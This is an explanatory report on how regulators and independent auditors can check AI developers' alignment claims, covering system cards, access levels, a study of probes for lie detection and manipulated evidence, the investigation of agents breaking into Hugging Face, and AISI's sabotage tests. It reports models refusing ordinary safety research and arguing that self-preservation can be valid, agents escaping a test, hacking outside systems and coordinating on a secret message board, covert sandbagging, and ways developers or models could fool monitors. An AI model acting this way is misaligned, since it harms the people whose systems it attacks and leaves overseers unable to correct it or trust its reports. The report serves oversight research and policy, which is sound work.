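# How far national AI regulators can audit claims about model alignment

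## What an alignment claim is and who checks it

Alignment is the degree to which an AI model's behaviour and apparent aims match what its developer and users intend. A model that deletes a customer's files to finish a job sooner is poorly aligned, even if it does the job well. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their models for such behaviour and publish what they find, mostly in system cards. A system card reports a developer's tests and safety conclusions for a model. Many of those conclusions are alignment claims, which are statements by the developer about how its model tends to behave, how well people can monitor it, or how much risk its misbehaviour poses.

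These claims now matter in practice because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have begun to work as agents. An agent receives a task and some tools (a browser, a command line, an email account) and takes many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

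### The basic terms

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has told it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both for the company's flagship model. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. To measure propensity, OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and placed an easier, off-limits target beside the permitted one. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did so in this test, although it is the more capable hacker.

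An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, run on a model, while an audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures some property of a model or a company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The auditors it proposes would do both, and would read governance records and interview staff as well as test models. Companies also audit themselves, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because they rarely see the results. An audit of an alignment claim is therefore an independent check of that claim against evidence, some of which comes from evaluations.

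### Five kinds of claim

An auditor has to know what kind of fact would make a claim true. The alignment claims developers made in 2026 concern five kinds of fact: observed behaviour, underlying tendency, monitorability, the process the developer followed, and overall risk.

A claim about observed behaviour covers a set of runs that have already happened. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce a new final turn for each. An automated monitor for misconduct flagged Astra 34 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times on the same tasks, at severity 3 or above, the level for behaviour that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to. An auditor with the logs could recount the tasks and flags. The counts still depend on some judgement, since one model assigned the flags and another simulated the tools' responses.

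Claims about a model's underlying tendencies also cover its behavior in runs that nobody has examined. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is "much less likely than recent models" to take hard-to-reverse actions or to act outside the boundaries people set for it. The evidence comes from thousands of simulated scenarios, but the claim is about how the model will behave for customers. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*, an Italian news report, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its instructions 85% less often than two earlier models across about 2,000 scenarios. A relative figure like this needs a base rate, because an 85% drop leaves a rate of 3% if the earlier rate was one run in five, but 0.03% if it was one in five hundred.

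OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, so it depends on both the model and its overseer. The monitor is often a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased. Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers asked it to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, it could do so undetected. The news outlet Transformer highlighted OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Lower monitorability also weakens other claims that rely on reading the chain of thought. OpenAI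 judged misconduct in the 54,218 coding tasks this way, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could in principle come from a model that reveals less.

Process claims are about what the developer did. OpenAI states that it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place in Astra's training. This matters because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce it. A company can also be wrong about its own training. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the outside safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Process claims can be checked against records such as training configurations and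 logs, which makes them the alignment claims most similar to what a financial auditor checks. They establish less about the model, since a careful process can still produce a badly behaved one.

The broadest alignment claims are about overall risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. There Anthropic breaks the rating into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that its list of threats is sufficient. Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that its models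 may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Before checking a one-word risk rating, an auditor would have to find out what separates "low" from "very low". In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, still rated Fable 5 as very low risk. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had moved the rating to "low", citing recent incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the "low" that Anthropic gave a later model, but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, makes a narrower objection to an earlier "very low". It argues that nothing shows the model to be unsafe,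 but that the evidence doesn't fully support the reassurance.

### One claim, taken apart

The sentence "when working as an agent, this model does not act outside the scope it was authorised for" is an invented example of an alignment claim that nobody can check as it stands. It closely resembles real claims. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that Astra is stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", and Anthropic's sentence about boundaries means much the same.

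| Words in the claim | What a reader cannot tell | What a checkable version would fix |
|---|---|---|
| "this model" | Which saved version, and with or without the product's safeguards | A named version and a list of active safeguards |
| "when working as an agent" | Which tools, instructions, reasoning setting and length of task | A described set of tasks and settings |
| "the scope it was authorised for" | Who sets the scope, and whether unwritten limits count | The written limits, plus any unwritten ones that testers will enforce |
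| "act outside" | Whether a failed attempt counts, and who decides | A list of actions and a method of judging them |
| "does not" | Never, or seldom | A maximum failure rate, with a stated confidence |

The choice of version matters because developers ship one model in several forms. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra without the product's safeguards to see whether it obeys restrictions. This is a sensible way to study the model, but the results are a poor guide to what customers will see.

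Test results can depend heavily on how the test is set up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as inserting harmful code into a simulated open-source project. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. A developer who tested only with the more explicit wording could truthfully publish a much lower figure.

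The word "authorised" is also hard to interpret. In AISI's runs, Astra often asked the user for permission. It sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had recognised them as automated. A strict reader would call that acting without authority, while another might blame the set-up.

As for the failure rate, OpenAI's card alone supports at least five different answers for Astra:

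- 0% in a test of whether it tries to get round Auto-review, a second model that blocks risky commands in Codex;
- 0.063% for serious flags in the simulated coding tasks;
- 3.4% for unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases, in mock workplaces where the model had no policy on when to ask for confirmation;
- 12% in AISI's exercises with the vaguer wording;
- 19% in a test of whether it looks for a way round an access-denied error or a similar warning.

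These tests count different things, so their figures do not contradict one another. But a developer citing the 0% and a critic citing the 19% could honestly disagree about whether the example claim is true. A version fit for an audit might read: "this named version of the model, in Codex with the standard instructions, at the highest reasoning setting and without outside safeguards, attempts any action on this list in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of this type". This claim is much narrower than the original and less useful for publicity.

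### Why a tendency is harder to check than an ability

A single success proves that a model has an ability, so Astra's legitimate solutions to 1.3% of the very hard hacking exercises show that it can solve some of them. But no number of good runs proves that a tendency is absent, because that claim also covers runs that nobody has made. Runs without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate under the conditions of the test. If the true failure rate were 2 in 500, a tester who stopped after 50 runs would see no failures about four times in five. OpenAI revised its alignment section six days after publication to make this point more fully, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

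Rare failures can also go unnoticed in existing records. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The fourth was in a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which the scan had missed and the company found only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The wider search is much more reassuring than the original scan, but it still relies on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

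Claims that a model *cannot* do something are also hard to prove, since the model may fail a test because of clumsy prompting or sandbagging. But testers can get closer to the model's real limit by using better tools and making more attempts. Pressuring a model to misbehave measures how it responds to pressure, so it doesn't similarly improve estimates of propensity, which is how the model behaves without that pressure.

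A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, found that Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against alignment. Evaluation awareness can also weaken evidence of misbehaviour. AISI noted that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are simulated, the 60 bad runs are much weaker evidence about the real world. So even an observed failure refutes a claim that a model "does not" do something only if the test resembled the conditions the claim is about.

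### Who does the checking

Four kinds of body do this work or parts of it, and they differ mainly in what they can compel.

Regulators with legal powers can demand evidence that a developer would rather not share. For frontier models, the main such regulator is the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many kinds of task, and the Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Lena also argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers largely decide what counts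 as safe or as a conclusive test. The developer would therefore decide what "scope" means in the example claim.

The AI Office is an EU body, and the AI Act moved the auditing of general-purpose models from national regulators to the Commission. Any action on the alignment of GPT-6 Astra would therefore fall mostly to the Commission rather than to a French or Polish authority.

National authorities in the EU remain responsible for supervising AI products, such as software for hiring, marking exams or medical diagnosis. Member states also designate notified bodies, independent organisations that, as Verma and colleagues explain, assess certain high-risk systems against the Act's requirements. These assessments cover the product and its paperwork rather than whether the underlying model tends to exceed its authority.

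Government testing institutes have technical staff but no power to compel developers to cooperate. The UK has AISI, and the United States has CAISSI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But their access depends on the developer's consent, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave AISI no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1.

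Private auditors work under contract or by agreement with the developer. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR looked at how far the model might speed up AI research, and it states that it did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. A customer who read only that outside evaluators had tested Opus 5.5 could easily have assumed that they had checked its alignment. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR and Apollo, want an industry of such auditors with much deeper access, so that the public need not rely on governments alone for the expertise. Both organizations would presumably gain business from this.

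## What auditors need to see: model access, data and computing power

An outside evaluator usually has black-box access to a model, which means sending it text through a programming interface and reading what comes back. Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access opens all of its internal workings to inspection. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests. The access a developer grants heavily affects what an auditor can say about an alignment claim.

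### What each kind of access is good for

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can check claims about its observed behaviour, such as how often it exceeds its authority on a fixed set of tasks. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard this level of access as the minimum for an informative audit and as less risky than deeper access. They also say the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, which is hard to accept for models that can recognise a test. Output access still carries some risk for the developer, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, because outsiders can use an ordinary interface to extract training data or train an imitation of the model.

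A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then picking one. An auditor who sees these probabilities can estimate how likely a bad output was even when the model didn't produce it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect this access to improve estimates of both capabilities and propensities. It should help with claims about very low failure rates, which take many tests to check by counting failures. But a competitor could use the same probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

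Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to infer something from them, such as whether the model is lying. Probes can help test claims about a model's underlying tendencies. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which the model seems not to tailor them. Developers worry that someone could reconstruct part of a model from its activations.

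The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. An auditor who has them can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards misbehaviour, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether this restores abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Auditors would need this sort of test to check Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The main risk of sharing the weights is theft, because anyone who copies them has the product. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

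The chain of thought is the main evidence for claims about monitorability, and it can also reveal intent. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), simple chain-of-thought monitoring caught models cheating on METR's tests while aware that users didn't want this. The outputs might have revealed the cheating, but not that the models knew it was unwanted. Developers guard raw reasoning closely because it may reveal how they trained the model.

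Model versions without safeguards help an auditor interpret a refusal. If the ordinary product refuses a harmful request, the model may lack the ability to help, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the answer. An auditor can separate these explanations by switching off the filters or testing a version that never had refusal training, and needs to do so to check any claim about overall risk that relies on safeguards. Such versions are dangerous to hand over, because a malicious evaluator could use one to prepare a cyberattack.

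Training data and reward records can help auditors check claims about how a model was trained. Tests on the finished model can't settle OpenAI's claim about how it graded Astra's chain of thought, but reward logs and the code that computed the rewards might. Charnock and colleagues list dataset proportions, filtering rules and controlled searches of the data among the things a developer could disclose. They wrote about dangerous capabilities, and their list omits reward records, so a regulator interested in alignment would have to add them. Disclosure could show competitors how the developer selects data, and perhaps expose personal information.

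Logs of a company's internal use of its models record what agents did in real work, sometimes before the models were released. An auditor could use them to run a search like the one Anthropic made after its four incidents. The logs can also reveal unreleased models, the layout of the company's systems and whatever its employees typed.

Staff interviews are most useful for checking process claims and learning what a dataset omits. They take up employees' time, and Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from one another.

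An auditor also needs enough time to use its access. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week or less. They argue that evaluators can often find only obvious problems in one to three weeks. The code also asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to release depends on the result.

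### The dispute over black-box testing

The current debate largely goes back to Casper and colleagues. When they wrote, the known voluntary audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, and a developer could describe almost any outside test as an audit. Their central argument is that acceptable answers to a finite number of queries do not guarantee acceptable answers to the rest. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

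Their own case also had gaps. They surveyed what each technique makes possible but did not measure how much better an auditor does with it. Some of their strongest examples came from image models, where an auditor can calculate how to adjust each pixel, which is harder to do with text. They acknowledged that human-written prompts were among the best attacks on language models, and that methods for interpreting activations were imperfect.

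*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real audit by setting up a game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the programming interface did not. This supports Casper and colleagues on claims about what a model is aiming at, the kind that matter most for alignment. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. The model in the game also did have a hidden objective, whereas a real auditor may not know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking.

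Other evidence is weaker. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which white-box probes for deception only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

### How much access is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how much model access, data and computing power help an auditor, which they simulated with a probe. They defined data as the number of queries to the model and computing power as the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. To vary access, they gave the probe only the model's output, then its raw score or output probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of its internal calculation) one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times with different random seeds.

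| | Fairness gap | Manipulated evidence | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27), Llama (70), Qwen (72) |
| Number of queries | From 4 to 100 for each estimate | From 1 to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
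| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated response) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the fairness task, which involved estimating the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, access hardly mattered. More queries cut the estimation error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little reason to examine the model's internals. The same is presumably true for an alignment claim about a failure rate on a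 fixed set of tasks.

Access mattered most for detecting manipulated evidence. In this simulation, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The developer chooses the input closest to the real query that produces the opposite answer with similar confidence. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Either answer is plausible on its own, so the probe would have had to learn the whole model to spot the false one.

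The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly keeps traces of the real input that later layers have lost, and those traces don't match the query the developer claims to have answered. With these gains, the average was about 0.69, which includes results from the smallest probes and the fewest queries. Using more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

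This is evidence for giving regulators deeper access when they don't fully trust the developer. But the simulated developer handed over genuine activations for the swapped input, and a real one could try to fake those too. Goyal and colleagues think faking activations would be harder than flipping an answer, but they add that catching it would take a sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

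The lie-detection task used real language models and an existing collection of their replies. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

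Here the first hidden layer to become visible, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Presumably the last layer already contains most of what separates an instructed lie from an honest answer, so earlier layers mostly repeat it. Data made up for some of the missing access, but not all:

- 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.90;
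- 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92;
- 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98.

With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept improving the score and where more data could make up for missing layers. A legal minimum for access based on tests of Gemma could therefore be too low for Mistral.

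The same probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. At 0.67, a probe ranks an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about one time in three. In the hardest case, a model under pressure from a harmful request gave a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral in that case, no better than guessing.

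More access sometimes lowered the scores. On the hardest kind of lie, scores were highest when the probe used only output probabilities, and they fell as hidden layers were added. Once the probe had access to hidden layers, more transcripts also lowered its average score on unseen lies, mainly beyond about 560 transcripts. The probe probably overfitted, learning features specific to its training examples, and may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. An auditor of a frontier model worries more about lies that nobody told the model to tell, so the 0.67 is a better guide than the 0.99, though the 0.67 is itself an average over a few known types of lie.

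Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, which are very unlike frontier models. All three tasks also relied on labelled examples. The researchers knew every true fairness gap, every swapped response and every lie, because they had trained the classifiers and staged the swaps themselves or used a labelled dataset. A real auditor may have no such labels, especially for a type of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. Another method might also score higher with the same resources. The study gave access to activations at most, so it didn't test how much auditors gain from weights and training data, which the winning team had in the hidden-objective game.

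These results show that the access an auditor needs depends on the claim, so asking only whether access is white-box is too crude for a regulator. Casper and colleagues were right that outputs can be insufficient, as the manipulation task clearly shows. But a detector built with deeper access can perform very well on familiar cases and fail on new ones. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

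### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much access a developer may grant when no law sets the terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They did not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms all these points, though its details make some of them look better.

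OpenAI had planned for two days on site and invited the team back twice. The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR's report puts the official start at 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later.

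The investigators could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the main model with different instructions to see whether it would do the same again, so the findings are mostly limited to observed behaviour. The terms of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Yet METR regards the motives behind such misbehaviour, and their origins in training and deployment, as the central questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

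Getting complete records took all three visits. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more. To test whether these were enough, it took a random sample of messages from the agents' secret message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It found the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied a much fuller set. METR estimated that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of agent activity on the board. An auditor who had accepted the first batch would have missed most of the attack without knowing it. Regulators could use the same kind of tracing, which takes little effort, to check whether the records they receive are complete.

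Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the models in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier complains that only people with computing power can now hold the laboratories to account. He also says the investigators lacked relevant files, which is truer of the early visits than of the last. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for each dataset.

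OpenAI let the team read raw chains of thought but allowed only thirty verbatim snippets in the published report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody should call such a report independent. That is a fair criticism of the terms, although the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

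Readers could also assume that the investigators checked more than they did. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. They thought OpenAI's filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

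### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Developers have good reasons to resist deeper access. If a model's weights leaked, others could take or misuse a model that was very expensive to build. Training records can contain trade secrets and personal data. Supervising visitors and preparing files also takes up skilled staff's time, although Charnock and colleagues think a dedicated contact person and standard procedures would reduce the burden.

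One reply is to let auditors run white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and then submit them to run on the real ones. They concede that nobody has worked out how to make such an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. An outsider could rebuild the model's parameters from some combinations of its internal numbers, so Casper and colleagues also want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

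Another reply is to have auditors work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare audits in secure rooms there to inspections of nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors. Charnock and colleagues add controls used in other industries, including temporary accounts, access only to the files a person needs, logs of everything visitors do, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already work under, would give these controls legal force. For personal data, a developer could allow controlled searches instead of handing over whole datasets.

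Privacy-preserving tools could reduce the need for trust between auditors and developers. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an auditor's test on a secret model without showing either side the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the underlying data. In principle, it could show that a reported answer came from the named model and input, which would rule out the swap that Goyal and colleagues simulated. But Charnock and colleagues say that these tools must become more efficient on large computations before auditors can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

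For now, on-site work seems the most practical option for a regulator. OpenAI let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at its offices, but tightly controlled what they could publish. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality could base a decision on such material without publishing it, although the public would have to trust the authority's account of what it had seen.

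## How a model's behaviour is tested and how far the results can be trusted

An auditor with access to a model still has to find out what it does when it gets a chance to misbehave. Waiting for this to happen to customers would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so testers build artificial situations in which a badly aligned model could do something wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such test, of whether four models would sabotage research into AI safety.

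### AISI's test for sabotage

AI companies use their own models as research assistants. A model that deliberately did poor safety research could make later models more dangerous, and researchers might take the poor work for an honest mistake. AISI therefore had each model act as a research assistant at an AI company and asked it to improve, change or monitor an AI model's behaviour. Every task offered ways to do the work badly on purpose.

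The four models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI could read the Claude models' full chain of thought but not GPT-5's. All four date from 2025, so the study is now more useful as a description of the method than as evidence about current models.

Each scenario combined four choices:

- the aim of the research, which was either sensitive (making a model less inclined to preserve itself, for example) or ordinary (improving its maths);
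- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one;
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

AISI changed one choice at a time, so it could see which choices affected behaviour. For instance, telling a model that the research would change a different model made no overall difference to how often it refused to help.

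### Automated auditing, step by step

AISI built its test on Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri uses language models to do most of the work that human testers would otherwise do by hand:

1. Someone writes a scenario. In the sabotage study the researchers assembled it from the four choices above. For a later test of GPT-6 Astra, they had a language model write 100 scenarios from detailed guidance.
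2. An evaluator model reads the scenario and plays everyone and everything around the tested model. It writes the instructions, answers as the user and makes up the results of any commands. AISI used Sonnet 4.5 for this.
3. The tested model responds, and the two continue for many turns.
4. If the tested model refuses, or remarks that this looks like a test, the evaluator can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
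5. A grader model reads the transcript and flags misbehaviour, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario.
6. People read some of the transcripts and correct the grader.

When the evaluator goes back, one scenario can have several endings, which complicates the counting. For example, a model may call the situation a test in the first attempt and not mention it in the second. AISI reports the results by the last attempt only, by whether the behaviour appeared in any attempt, and by the average over all attempts. The last attempt tends to show the least suspicion because the evaluator has been steering away from it, so a developer who published only that figure would make its test look more convincing than it was.

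The evaluator can also spoil a test. Without close guidance, it gave the tested model suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. AISI fixed this by copying the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An evaluator told to look for misalignment also made some ordinary research tasks objectionable. It turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about solving pupils' homework for them, which models sometimes refused to do.

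Human review mostly catches false alarms. The grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. AISI's staff read some of these, and every one they read was a false positive, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for an approach that wasn't the best. Sabotage that the grader missed is harder to find, because reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal it and AISI had no confirmed case to tune the grader on. Testers can plant made-up cases and count how many the grader catches, as OpenAI does to validate the most serious category of its own misconduct monitor.

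The independence of the tests is also open to question, because Sonnet 4.5 was both the evaluator and one of the tested models, and its developer, Anthropic, made the testing tool. Nothing in the results suggests that this helped Anthropic, but a regulator would probably want to repeat some runs with another company's model as the evaluator.

### What AISI found

AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, mostly when the research had a sensitive aim. Their responses included arguments that self-preservation could sometimes be valid, that the models should not take part in their own training, and that a change was too far-reaching to make without human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the test, when an AISI researcher asked for help formatting the scenario descriptions for this study.

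Open refusal differs from sabotage because the researcher knows the work has not been done. But refusals leave less evidence about sabotage, because a model that declines a task has no chance to do it badly. When models working alone refused, AISI sent automatic notices asking them to continue, and some did so after two or three.

Evaluation awareness was common. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. With reasoning off, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it was unaware. AISI also concedes that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and such a model would have passed.

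AISI published an update on 27 April 2026 about how it tests more recent models for this kind of sabotage. It later ran its sabotage tests on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that AISI found no sabotage and very few refusals.

### How much a clean record proves

A result of "no sabotage" means that testers saw none in a limited number of runs. The rewritten example claim in the first section, that a named model attempts any action on a list in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of a given type, would also be based on a limited number of runs.

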